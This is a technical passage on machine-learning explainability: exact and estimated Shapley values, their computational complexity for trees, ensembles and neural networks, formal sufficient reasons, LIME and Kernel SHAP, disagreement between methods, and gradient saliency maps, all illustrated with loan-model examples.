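TreeSHAP avoids running the model on every subset of features, but it works only on trees. For a neural network with 60 inputs, evaluating every subset would take more than 36 years for a single explanation, even at a billion subsets a second. Whether a faster exact method exists depends on the form of the model, the kind of Shapley value, and whether the user wants to explain a score or a decision.

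### Sums and products

Computing Shapley values for linear regression doesn't require evaluating subsets of features because, as with the scorecard, a feature contributes the same amount whatever order the features are added in. The feature's Shapley value is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, where $w_i$ is its weight.

Things look worse for a model that multiplies functions of single features, $f(x) = g_1(x_1)\cdots g_d(x_d)$, because there the contribution of one feature does depend on the others. But the Shapley formula gives equal weight to all subsets of the same size, so only the total for each size matters. Let $a_j$ be the value of $g_j$ for the applicant and $b_j$ its value for the baseline, and multiply out

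$$\prod_{j \neq i}(b_j + a_j t) = c_0 + c_1 t + \dots + c_{d-1}t^{d-1}.$$

The coefficient $c_k$ is the sum of the products for all subsets of $k$ features, which gives

$$\phi_i = (a_i - b_i)\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\frac{k!\,(d-k-1)!}{d!}\,c_k.$$

Multiplying out the brackets one at a time takes roughly $d^2$ steps. For 60 features that is a few thousand, compared with $10^{18}$ subsets.

Since Shapley values add up across the terms of a sum, the same method works for any model that is a short sum of such products. A decision tree has this form because each leaf multiplies its output by a series of tests that equal 1 if the applicant passes and 0 if she fails. Many kernel models also have this form. A kernel model compares a new case with every training example and adds up the weighted similarities, and the popular Gaussian kernel measures similarity as a product with one factor per feature. Mohammadi,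 Chau and Muandet (2025) use this structure in *Computing Exact Shapley Values in Polynomial Time for Product-Kernel Methods*. The method suits Gaussian processes, which return a prediction and its uncertainty, because their average prediction is also a weighted sum of similarities.

Shapley values can also be computed exactly for some neural networks. A graph network works on linked items, such as the atoms of a molecule, and each layer updates an atom's numbers using only those of its neighbours. After two layers, an atom's result depends only on atoms at most two links away. If a molecule has 30 atoms, each with at most six others within that distance, and the network adds up the 30 results, then each result's Shapley values, with atoms as the players, require evaluating at most $2^7 = 128$ subsets. The whole molecule therefore needs at most 3,840 evaluations. Muschalik, Fumagalli and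 colleagues (2025) developed an exact algorithm along these lines in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*. The shortcut no longer helps if every item is close to every other, or if the network combines the results in a more complicated way than addition.

### Easy and hard cases

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Doubling $n$ multiplies $n^2$ by four but squares an exponential such as $2^n$. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, such as fitting exams into a timetable without clashes. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers think none exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions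 to any problem whose solutions are quick to check, which is probably harder than finding one.

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) sorts models by these standards. The table gives its results for explaining a single output. "Hard" means that a polynomial-time algorithm would prove P = NP, and a dash marks a case the paper leaves open. The last column covers both interventional and conditional values, which are the same when features are independent.

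| Model | One baseline | Interventional, over a dataset | Conditional, over a dataset | Independent features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Single decision tree | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Tree ensemble that adds outputs (regression) | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Tree ensemble that counts votes (classification) | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard | #P-hard |
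| Neural network with sigmoid units | hard | hard | – | NP-hard |
| Recurrent network with ReLU units | hard | hard | – | NP-hard |

The choice between interventional and conditional averaging, which depended on purpose in the loan example, therefore also affects how hard the values are to compute. Conditional values are hard to compute even for linear regression, because each subset of known features matches a different group of records, and the calculation no longer splits into pieces that involve one feature each. A bank that wants exact conditional values from a dataset has no guarantee of getting them in reasonable time, however simple its model is.

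TreeSHAP averages over a list of records. Marzouk and colleagues showed that interventional values for trees and linear models can still be computed in polynomial time when a hidden Markov model describes the population instead. This kind of probability model can represent dependence between features. Their proof converts the trees and linear models into weighted automata, which read the features in order and multiply one matrix for each. The expansion above still works if matrices replace the numbers $a_j$ and $b_j$.

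### Why a vote is harder than a sum

When an ensemble takes a majority vote of its trees, no formula can recover its Shapley values from those of the separate trees. Suppose three trees look at three yes-or-no features, with an input of all 1s and a baseline of all 0s. The first tree outputs the AND of features 1 and 2, the second outputs feature 3, and the third always outputs 0. A majority needs two votes, so the ensemble outputs 1 only if all three features are 1, and each feature's Shapley value is ⅓. If the first tree outputs the OR of features 1 and 2 instead, its own Shapley values are still ½ and ½, as the AND and OR example at the start of the report showed. The other two trees are unchanged, but the ensemble's values become ⅙, ⅙ and ⅔. If the ensemble added the trees' outputs instead of taking a vote, its values would be ½, ½ and 1 in both cases.

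Marzouk and colleagues use a larger vote of this kind to prove that computing Shapley values exactly is hard for tree ensembles. They start from 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem of deciding whether any setting of the variables meets every condition in a list, where a condition might be "a or b or not c". For each of the $m$ conditions, they build a tree that votes yes if the condition holds and one extra feature equals 1. They add $m-1$ trees that always vote no, so yes wins only if every condition holds. With an all-0 baseline and an all-1 input, each subset of features corresponds to one setting of the variables. The extra feature's Shapley value is above zero exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution, so a fast way to compute that value would also solve 3-SAT quickly. For neural networks, they start from weighted voting, where it is hard to decide whether a given shareholder can ever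 swing the result.

A vote can still be written as a sum of products, with one product for each way of choosing a leaf from every tree. Three trees with 64 leaves each have 262,144 combinations, which is manageable. With 500 such trees, the number of combinations has more than 900 digits. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, prove more generally that exact Shapley values for a vote can be computed in polynomial time if the features are independent and the number of trees is fixed. Making the trees small does not help if there are many of them, so a few deep trees are a better choice than many shallow ones when a developer needs exact explanations of a vote.

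Applying a threshold can make exact Shapley values hard to compute, as voting does, even for a single linear model. The exact values for a scorecard's total can be found by subtraction. But Bassan and colleagues list the values for a linear classifier's yes-or-no output as #P-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in the counting class #P, but no harder. A bank could still compute them in practice, because the difficulty comes from weights with many digits and scorecards use small whole numbers. With 30 features worth up to 100 points each, only 3,001 totals are possible, and a program can count how many subsets lead to each total as it works through the features. Bassan and colleagues prove that this kind of counting is enough for single linear classifiers.

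Lenders usually avoid the problem by explaining the score before the threshold is applied. Boosted trees add their outputs to get the log-odds, and some random forests average their trees' probabilities. In both cases, exact Shapley values can be computed efficiently. However, they explain the score rather than the refusal, so a feature can account for a large share of the score even if the decision would have been the same without it.

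### Sufficient reasons

A second family of methods provides explanations with guarantees instead of dividing credit among features. A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that keeps the model's output the same however the other features change. A contrastive reason is a set of features that can be changed to get a different output. Researchers in this area, often called formal or logic-based explanation, treat the model as a mathematical object and prove that each reason holds for every possible input.

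The small loan tree from the previous section refuses applicants with a short history and high credit use, and applicants with a long history, high credit use and a late payment. The refused woman has a short history, high credit use and a late payment. Her refusal has two sufficient reasons, and neither would remain sufficient if any part were removed. One is her short history and high credit use, which is also her path through the tree. The other is her high credit use and late payment, because the tree refuses anyone with both, whatever their history. Credit use is part of both reasons, so changing it alone would get her approved.

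One way to find such a reason is to start with all the features and drop each in turn unless dropping it could change the output. The result is subset-minimal, meaning that no other feature can be dropped, though a different set of features might give a smaller reason. The method takes one check per feature, so it is fast whenever the check is fast. For a tree, the check is whether all leaves compatible with the fixed values give the same output. For a linear classifier, it is whether the decision stays the same when every free feature is set to its least favourable value.

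Finding the smallest sufficient reason is a separate problem with different answers. The table combines the results that Bassan and colleagues proved or collected. Its last row covers Shapley values for independent features.

| Task | Linear classifier | Decision tree | Voting ensemble of either | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | hard | hard |
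| Find the smallest contrastive reason | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | polynomial | NP-hard | harder still | harder still |
| Compute Shapley values | #P-hard | polynomial | #P-hard | #P-hard |

"Harder still" marks problems that would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly. Trees are easier to explain than linear classifiers if the user wants Shapley values, but harder if she wants the smallest sufficient reason. For a linear classifier, one finds that reason by first fixing the features whose change could lower the score the most.

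Combining just two linear classifiers makes every task in the table hard, although finding the smallest sufficient reason reaches its full "harder still" rating with five. The proof for two classifiers starts from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether any selection from a list of numbers adds up to a given target. One classifier checks that the total is at least the target and the other that it is at most the target, so both accept only if the total equals the target.

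Decision lists and decision sets, which people often regard as the most readable models, can be surprisingly hard to explain. A decision list applies the first rule that matches, while a decision set gives one answer if any rule matches and a default answer otherwise. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) find that some explanations are harder to compute for decision sets than for trees. For both sets and lists, it is hard to find the smallest contrastive reason, which is the smallest set of features that could be changed to alter the prediction. The computing time can rise steeply with the number of features to change.

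Finding the fewest features to change is easier in a tree than in a decision set. In a tree, an algorithm can check each leaf with the other outcome, count how many of the applicant's features would have to change to reach it, and take the smallest count. In a decision set, an applicant who matches twenty refusal rules has to break all twenty. She needs the smallest group of features that includes at least one from each rule, which is another well-known hard problem, and changing them must not trigger a new rule.

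Computational complexity is therefore a poor measure of what people can read. These results describe how the computation grows as models get larger, so they give little reason to reject the three-rule list that Rudin recommends, where anyone can try every change by hand. They matter more for a list of several hundred rules, even though each rule is clear on its own.

Another practical weakness of sufficient reasons is that they must hold for every possible input, including absurd ones, so they can grow to include nearly all the features. A common remedy is to require only that the output stay the same with, say, 95 per cent probability when the other features vary. But then fixing another feature can lower that probability. Suppose all eight combinations of the loan tree's three features are equally likely, and consider an approved applicant with a long history, high credit use and no late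 payment. With nothing fixed, the tree approves five combinations in eight. With her high credit use fixed, it approves one in four. Dropping features one at a time can therefore stop at a set that still contains a smaller valid reason, and Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, report that finding even a subset-minimal reason of this kind is NP-hard for a single tree. They also prove that this difficulty disappears for explanations of the whole model, which average the probability over all inputs. Fixing another feature never lowers that average, so dropping features one at a time works even for a neural network, provided the averages come from a fixed dataset.

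### Bracketing the exact values of a neural network

A hardness proof shows that no known algorithm is fast for every network, but not how long the computation takes for the networks people train. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an algorithm that computes a lower and an upper bound on each Shapley value and tightens them until they meet. The algorithm uses a technique from neural network verification, which proves statements about all the inputs in a region at once.

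The algorithm first treats all subsets of the other features as one group. It works out the least and the most that feature $i$ could add to the output for any subset in the group, by passing ranges of numbers through the network layer by layer. Then it splits the group in two, with some feature $j$ present in one half and absent in the other, and repeats. If a group has $s$ features settled so far, $r$ of them present, its subsets carry a combined Shapley weight of

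$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}.$$

The weighted sum of the groups' lower bounds is a lower bound on $\phi_i$, and the weighted sum of their upper bounds is an upper bound. For example, AND can be written as the one-unit network $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. At the input (1,1), before splitting on whether feature 2 is present, feature 1 adds between 0 and 1, so its Shapley value lies between 0 and 1. After the split, feature 1 adds exactly 0 when feature 2 is absent and exactly 1 when it is present. Each case has weight ½, so both bounds equal ½.

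In this tiny case the algorithm visits every subset. It saves time on larger networks when the bounds for a group meet early, because that settles every subset in the group at once. In the extreme case of a linear model, the first pass gives the exact answer. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so a few splits may be enough to confine a group to one linear piece.

Boetius and colleagues ran the algorithm on ten inputs from each of several standard datasets, with 100 background records and a ten-minute limit. "Within 10%" means each Shapley value can differ from the midpoint of its bounds by at most a tenth of the network's output. Times are medians in seconds, and a dash means the run reached the time limit or ran out of GPU memory.

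| Dataset | Features | Hidden units | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 32 + 32 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| German credit | 20 | 8 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Mushrooms | 22 | 8 | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| Credit card default | 23 | 64 + 64 + 64 | 127 | 132 | 133 |
| Cars | 25 | 32 + 32 | 81 | 213 | 316 |
| Steel faults | 27 | 8 + 8 | 37 | 322 | – |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 32 + 32 | 49 | 322 | – |
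| Annealing | 38 | 32 + 32 | 269 | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | 32 + 32 | 13 | – | – |

Plain enumeration was faster on the first two datasets, at 4 and 9 seconds, but ran out of memory on all the others. On three further datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features, Verified SHAP could not produce tight bounds either. The difficulty did not depend only on the size of the network. Two of the networks for those three datasets had 16 hidden units or fewer, while on the mushroom data the run time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters as the hidden layer went from 1 unit to 32,768. Boetius and colleagues think the larger mushroom networks had learned much the same decision boundary as the small ones. The activation function mattered more than size. A network with smooth tanh units took 670 seconds, compared with 25 for the same design with ReLU.

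In their most striking run, they explained a network that reads handwritten digits. They divided an image into 64 squares, which makes $2^{64}$ subsets, and computed the exact Shapley values in 34 seconds. The baseline probably helped a good deal, because it replaced missing squares with black. Much of a digit image is already black, so removing those squares changes nothing. The method found large groups of subsets with the same output. Such groups would be less common with a baseline that altered every square.

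These results support the view that typical cases can be fast even though the worst case is hard, at least for networks with a few dozen inputs. A user can also tell early whether a run is likely to finish, because the width of the first bounds correlated strongly with the number of groups the algorithm later needed.

An estimate from a few thousand sampled subsets is often enough for someone who only wants to know which three features matter most. Exact values are more useful for deciding a close ranking, such as which reasons go on a refusal notice, and for measuring how wrong the estimates are. A single run of a sampling method such as Kernel SHAP is much faster than Verified SHAP, but it gives no indication of its own error. Boetius and colleagues therefore repeated each estimate 100 times to measure the spread. On the mushroom and car data, the 100 repetitions took longer than computing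 the exact values, and the estimates never became as accurate within the available memory.

### The objection that exact values can mislead

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva argue in *On the Failings of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2024) that Shapley values can misrepresent which features are relevant to a prediction, even when computed exactly. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one subset-minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. They construct classifiers for which an irrelevant feature has a larger Shapley value than a relevant one, or for which a relevant feature has a value of zero.

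An invented decision tree for pricing loans shows how this can happen. Borrowers in a guarantee scheme pay a surcharge of 1 percentage point, whatever their credit history. Outside the scheme, borrowers with a long history pay no surcharge and those with a short history pay 4 points. The four combinations are equally common, so the average surcharge is 1.5 points. Consider a borrower in the scheme with a long history, who pays 1 point. Her membership is a sufficient reason by itself, because she would pay the same with a short history. Her history belongs to no minimal sufficient reason.

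| Known about the borrower | Average surcharge |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 |
| In the scheme | 1 |
| Long history | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 |

Adding membership first lowers the average from 1.5 to 1, and adding it second raises the average from 0.5 to 1. These effects cancel, so membership has a Shapley value of 0. Adding history first lowers the average by 1, and adding it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is −½. The exact values therefore attribute the whole difference from the average to history, which could not have affected her surcharge, and none of it to membership, which determined the surcharge.

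A defender of Shapley values can reply that they divide up the gap between this borrower's surcharge and the average one, and that a long history is associated with lower surcharges in this population. On that reading the values are correct, and the mistake is to treat them as a list of what determined the price. But the borrower is likely to read them that way. The objection shows only that this can happen, because constructed examples do not show how often fitted models behave like this one.

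One repair keeps the Shapley formula but sets $v(S)$ to 1 when the features in $S$ form a sufficient reason and to 0 when they do not. Scheme membership then gets a Shapley value of 1 and history gets 0, as Huang and Marques-Silva's definition of relevance would suggest. Each evaluation of $v$ requires checking whether $S$ is a sufficient reason, which is quick for a tree but hard for a voting ensemble or a neural network. For ensembles and networks of this kind, the repaired values would be even less practical to compute than the original ones.

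## LIME and Kernel SHAP, which explain any model from its outputs

TreeSHAP and Verified SHAP both need the model's internals. A bank that buys its credit model from another company may only be able to submit an applicant's data and receive a score. That bank can still use LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, or Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. Both methods remove some of the input's features, record how the output changes, and fit a linear surrogate to the results.

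### Perturb, query, weight and fit

Suppose an input has $M$ features that a person would recognize, such as the columns of a loan application or the words of an email. Both methods follow the same four steps.

1. Make $N$ altered copies of the input, each with a random set of features removed. A list $z$ of ones and zeros records which features a copy keeps.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the output, $v(z)$.
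3. Give each copy a weight, $\pi(z)$.
4. Find the linear function $\phi_0 + \phi_1 z_1 + \dots + \phi_M z_M$ that comes closest to the recorded outputs, with heavier copies counting for more. The coefficients $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_M$ are the attributions.

LIME gives the most weight to copies that resemble the original. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, writes a version for text as

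$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{n=1}^{N} \pi(z^{(n)})\bigl(v(z^{(n)}) - \phi_0 - \phi^{\top} z^{(n)}\bigr)^2 + \alpha\lVert\phi\rVert^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $D(z)$ is the cosine distance between a copy and the original. It equals $1 - \sqrt{k/M}$ for a copy that keeps $k$ of the $M$ features. The user chooses $\sigma$, the width of the neighbourhood. The term with $\alpha$ shrinks the coefficients towards zero, which makes them vary less when there are few copies. For numerical data, LIME can also draw new values for a feature instead of switching it on and off.

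Kernel SHAP uses a different weight:

$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}.$$

Kernel SHAP gives infinite weight to the copy with every feature and the copy with none, so the surrogate must match the model exactly on both, which guarantees completeness. Of the other copies, those that keep very few or nearly all of the features weigh the most. With ten features, a copy that keeps one or nine weighs 70 times as much as a copy that keeps five.

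Lundberg and Lee chose these weights because a fit to all $2^M$ possible copies returns the exact Shapley values. This is easy to check with two features. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the outputs with only the first or only the second feature present, and $v_{12}$ the output with both, all measured from the output with neither. The two middle copies have equal weight, so the fit minimizes $(v_1-\phi_1)^2 + (v_2-\phi_2)^2$ subject to $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = v_{12}$. The solution is

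$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v_1 + (v_{12} - v_2)\bigr],$$

the average of what the first feature adds when it comes first and when it comes second. With more than about twenty features, nobody runs all the copies, and Kernel SHAP returns an estimate.

### How the settings change the explanation

The neighbourhood width can completely change LIME's explanation. The table shows LIME's explanations of the functions AND and OR at the input (1,1), using all four copies and no penalty term. The copy with no features counts as distance 1.

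| Attribution of each feature | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, $\sigma$ = 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LIME, $\sigma$ = 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| LIME, very large $\sigma$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the narrow neighbourhood, the copies that lack one feature have much more weight than the copy that lacks both, so each coefficient gives the effect of removing a single feature, which is 1 for AND and 0 for OR. In the wide neighbourhood, all four copies have equal weight, and AND and OR get the same explanation, as they do from Kernel SHAP.

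A narrow neighbourhood also needs more copies. If the program tosses a coin to decide whether to remove each of 20 features, only about one copy in 5,000 will have lost two features or fewer, so a narrow fit to 5,000 copies has only about one close copy to use. The program can avoid this by first choosing how many features to remove and then which ones. Even so, halving the random error takes four times as many copies. Kernel SHAP runs the model many times for each copy, because it usually fills in the missing features from a background sample of records and averages the outputs. With 3,000 copies and 100 background records, one explanation takes 300,000 runs of the model.

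This randomness can change what a user concludes from an explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that rerunning LIME changed its ranking of the features more than grouping age into bins did. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) ran Kernel SHAP five times on each prediction of a neural network for tabular data. On two datasets, the feature that ranked highest overall came first in about 96 to 97 per cent of runs. On a third, about consumer credit, it came first in only 70 per cent, or 80 per cent with a more careful choice of background records. A bank that ran the method once on that dataset could list the wrong feature first in a refusal notice.

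### Inputs that the model never saw

Like interventional averaging and the deletion tests, both methods can run the model on unrealistic inputs. The model needs a value in every column of a table, so the program has to replace a removed feature with another value. Take the applicant who has used 80 per cent of her credit limit, and suppose the model also uses the number of credit cards she has. If the program replaces that number with a zero from the background sample, the model scores an applicant who has no credit cards but has used 80 per cent of the limit on them.

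The learning algorithm fitted the model to real applicants and never corrected its errors on impossible ones, so the model's outputs for impossible applicants depend on how the algorithm happened to extrapolate. The surrogate is fitted to these outputs as though they were as reliable as any others. Narrowing LIME's neighbourhood reduces the number of replaced features, but replacing one feature was enough to create an impossible applicant in the example. A developer can also deliberately build a harmful model that appears harmless when explained by such methods.

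A word can be removed from text in two ways, both imperfect. Deleting it keeps the remaining words next to each other, as in ordinary writing, but Delaunay notes that replacing it with a placeholder keeps every other word in position. However, many language models were not trained on text containing such a placeholder.

Delaunay also tested Kernel SHAP on 86 cases with planted logical rules, where the right answer was known. The models were language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of options instead of writing text. In the OR cases, one trigger is enough to push the probability close to 1, so a second trigger hardly changes it. Kernel SHAP recovered the interaction between the triggers in 57 to 82 per cent of these cases when run on the probabilities, and in 89 to 100 per cent when run on the log-odds, which have no upper limit. Both versions used the same 512 copies of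 each input. Users should therefore also report the output scale, although planted rules are simpler than most of what a model learns from data.

### The impossibility theorem

Even exact attributions, computed on realistic inputs, leave some questions open. Consider a model with a single feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, and compare two functions:

$$f(z) = z \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(z) = 3z - 2z^2.$$

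Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method must give the feature an attribution of 1 in both cases. But the slope at $z = 1$ is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$, so raising $z$ to 1.01 raises $f$ to 1.01 and lowers $g$ to about 0.99. If $z$ were an applicant's income and the output were her credit score, a small pay rise would raise her score under $f$ and lower it under $g$.

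*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result of this kind for methods that are complete and linear. Linearity means that when models are added together, their attributions add up too. A model that is a sum of one-feature curves can then be explained curve by curve, so adding features does not remove the ambiguity in the example. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does integrated gradients, a method for neural networks.

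The result also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that bend between the baseline and the input, which is true of neural networks but not of linear models. The question has to be about the model's behaviour near the input, such as whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output. The baseline, or part of it, has to lie outside that neighbourhood so that the function has room to bend.

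Under these assumptions, attributions can be no better than guessing. Suppose an analyst uses a rule, possibly randomized, to turn attributions into a yes or no. The rule receives the same attribution for $f$ and $g$, so it gives a yes with the same probability $p$ for both. It is right about $f$ with probability $p$ and about $g$ with probability $1 - p$. Its guaranteed success rates on the two kinds of model therefore add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

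This worst-case result proves that models exist on which the analyst's rule fails, but the rule might still work on the models people train. The theorem also does not cover LIME, whose coefficients need not add up to the change in output. In the narrow neighbourhood above, they sum to 2 for AND. A LIME surrogate fitted to values drawn evenly on both sides of $z = 1$ would have a slope of −1 for $g$, which correctly answers the question about the pay rise. If LIME instead switched the feature between 1 and 0, it would give 1, like SHAP.

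The theorem limits what a person can infer from one method's attributions. It does not address how to divide the difference between the output and the baseline output, which is what Shapley values are defined to do. Sarpong and Commey read too much into the theorem when they describe it as showing that disagreement between methods is mathematically unavoidable.

For the questions it does cover, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model directly. They find that once the user has specified the question, repeated evaluation can do better than many elaborate attribution methods. For example, one run of the model with one number changed shows whether an applicant would be approved if she used only 40 per cent of her credit limit. This requires no more access to the model than LIME does, and the altered applicant is usually realistic.

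Direct queries also have limits. Running the model at 1.01 does not show what it does at 1.005 unless the model is reasonably smooth. Someone who does not yet know what to test in a model with 30 inputs must choose among 30 single features, 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. Attributions can help them decide which to try first, as long as someone then runs the model to check.

### How often the methods disagree

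Many analysts run several methods on the same prediction and hope that the results agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one, and 21 had run into disagreements. They minded when explanations gave different top features, a different order or opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, because they considered those incomparable between methods. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

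The study then measured disagreement with LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on gradients. It used four datasets:

- COMPAS, with seven features of 4,937 criminal defendants;
- German Credit, with twenty features of 1,000 loan applicants;
- AG News, a collection of 127,600 sentences sorted by topic;
- photographs from ImageNet and the PASCAL collection.

Sampling noise probably explains little of what the researchers found. They increased the number of samples until the explanations settled, and on COMPAS they ran Kernel SHAP on all 128 subsets of the features, which makes it exact.

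Agreement between methods varied widely around the single median that Sarpong and Commey report for the study. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The top-five lists overlapped more, but this is a weak test with seven features, because two random lists would share 71 per cent of their entries on average. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has more features.

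On news text, the researchers compared each method's top 11 words. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one word in ten held the same rank in both lists. That is low, but the measure is strict. If two lists are identical except that the last word of one is at the top of the other, every word has a different rank and the agreement is zero.

Photographs produced both the highest and the lowest agreement between methods. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions of an image, shared 95 per cent of their top regions. For 92 per cent, they also agreed on whether the region counted for or against the predicted label. The gradient methods scored single pixels, and the scores from two of them, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Methods have fewer ways to differ when they score large regions, so the high agreement between LIME and Kernel SHAP may be due as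 much to the regions as to the methods.

To see how people choose between conflicting explanations, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of them to another 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry. For each pair of methods, the researchers picked the defendant on whom the two agreed most, yet in 68 per cent of responses participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Participants favoured Kernel SHAP in 67 per cent of the disagreements that involved it. They often chose a method because it had better theory or a newer paper behind it, or because its explanation matched their intuition. An analyst who chooses the explanation that seems most plausible will tend to discard those that could reveal a fault in the model.

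Fourteen participants said they met such conflicts in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as using the best-documented package, and five had no way to decide. The study's headline figure of 86 per cent is these twelve of the fourteen, so it is based on very few people. The other two would measure faithfulness, but this may not settle the conflict either, because Shanklin and colleagues proved that the standard tests can rank two explanations in opposite orders.

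*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found a similar pattern in credit data. Out of seventeen features, SHAP and LIME had eight in common among their top ten, where chance would give about six. They agreed much less on the order. LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP, and the rank correlation on the shared features was too weak to rule out chance. The order matters for credit refusal notices because they list only the first few reasons.

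Attributions can also change when the method stays the same but the model changes. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied only SHAP to different classes of model whose predictions agreed, and found that the attributions differed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, argues that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because retraining an equally accurate model can reverse their order. If LIME on one model conflicts with SHAP on another, an analyst cannot tell from that comparison whether the method or the model caused the conflict.

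### Whether disagreement means that a method is wrong

Defenders reply that the methods should give different results because they compute different quantities. Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct. Even attributions with opposite signs can be compatible. At the input, the function $g$ has a gradient of −1 and a Shapley value of 1, because the applicant's income raised her score compared with the baseline, but a further rise in income would lower her score. The two explanations of the bankruptcy may have been compatible in the same way.

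The reply is sound, but it does not apply when two runs of one method disagree, which is plain error. Users must also work out which quantity they need, and most participants in the disagreement study did not choose on that basis. Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, think the field has encouraged the confusion by promising vague benefits such as trust. They argue that current algorithms can only help with questions about how to represent a model as a simple function of attributes that people understand. Such an algorithm may help someone learn how a spam filter sorts her email, but what makes an email spam is a question about email, and the filter may be wrong about it.

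Another response is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more about them, with the developer setting how much. This would spare analysts some choices between conflicting explanations, but agreement is not evidence of faithfulness. Kernel SHAP and LIME with a wide neighbourhood agree perfectly on AND and OR, yet their attributions don't distinguish the two functions.

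## Saliency maps on image classifiers

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so LIME and Kernel SHAP can handle it only if the user first merges the pixels into regions. Someone with access to the network can use gradients instead. Backpropagation, which is used to train neural networks, works backwards through the layers from the output and gives the gradient for all the pixels in one pass. Most saliency maps for image classifiers start from this gradient, and researchers have also used them for game-playing agents. Two gradient maps of the same photograph can be almost unrelated, as the disagreement study found, so researchers have devised several tests of which maps reflect the network.

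### Four ways to compute a map

Let $S(x)$ be the network's score for one class. The plain gradient map gives pixel $i$ the value $\partial S/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the score changes as that pixel changes. This method needs a differentiable model, which rules out decision trees, because their output is constant except where it jumps.

The gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to the input, so it can miss features that are responsible for the output. For example, OR can be written as $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$. At the input (1,1), a small change in either feature leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are 0, even though the features are the reason the output is 1. Researchers call this saturation.

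Integrated gradients avoids the problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the image and multiplying by how far the pixel has moved:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The attributions satisfy completeness. In practice, a program adds up the gradients at a few dozen points on the line, usually starting from a black image. For OR, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so each feature gets ½. For AND, in the form $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, the gradient is 0 on the first half and 1 on the second, so each feature again gets ½, as with Shapley values. The plain gradient distinguishes the two functions at (1,1), where it is 1 for AND and 0 for OR. The straight line is also a choice, and Sarpong and Commey list alternatives such as adaptive paths and paths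 defined by a generative model.

Guided backpropagation produces maps that look sharper by changing the backward pass. It was designed for networks with ReLU neurons, which output $\max(0, z)$. When the gradient reaching such a neuron from the layer above is negative, the method replaces it with zero. Suppose a pixel feeds two active neurons, each with weight 1, and the class score is twice the first neuron's output minus three times the second's. The true gradient is 2 − 3 = −1, so brightening the pixel slightly would lower the score, but guided backpropagation drops the −3 and gives +2.

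Grad-CAM needs convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a grid showing where its pattern occurs. Let $A^k$ be the grid from filter $k$ in the last convolutional layer, and let $Z$ be the number of cells in it. Then

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{map} = \max\Bigl(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr).$$

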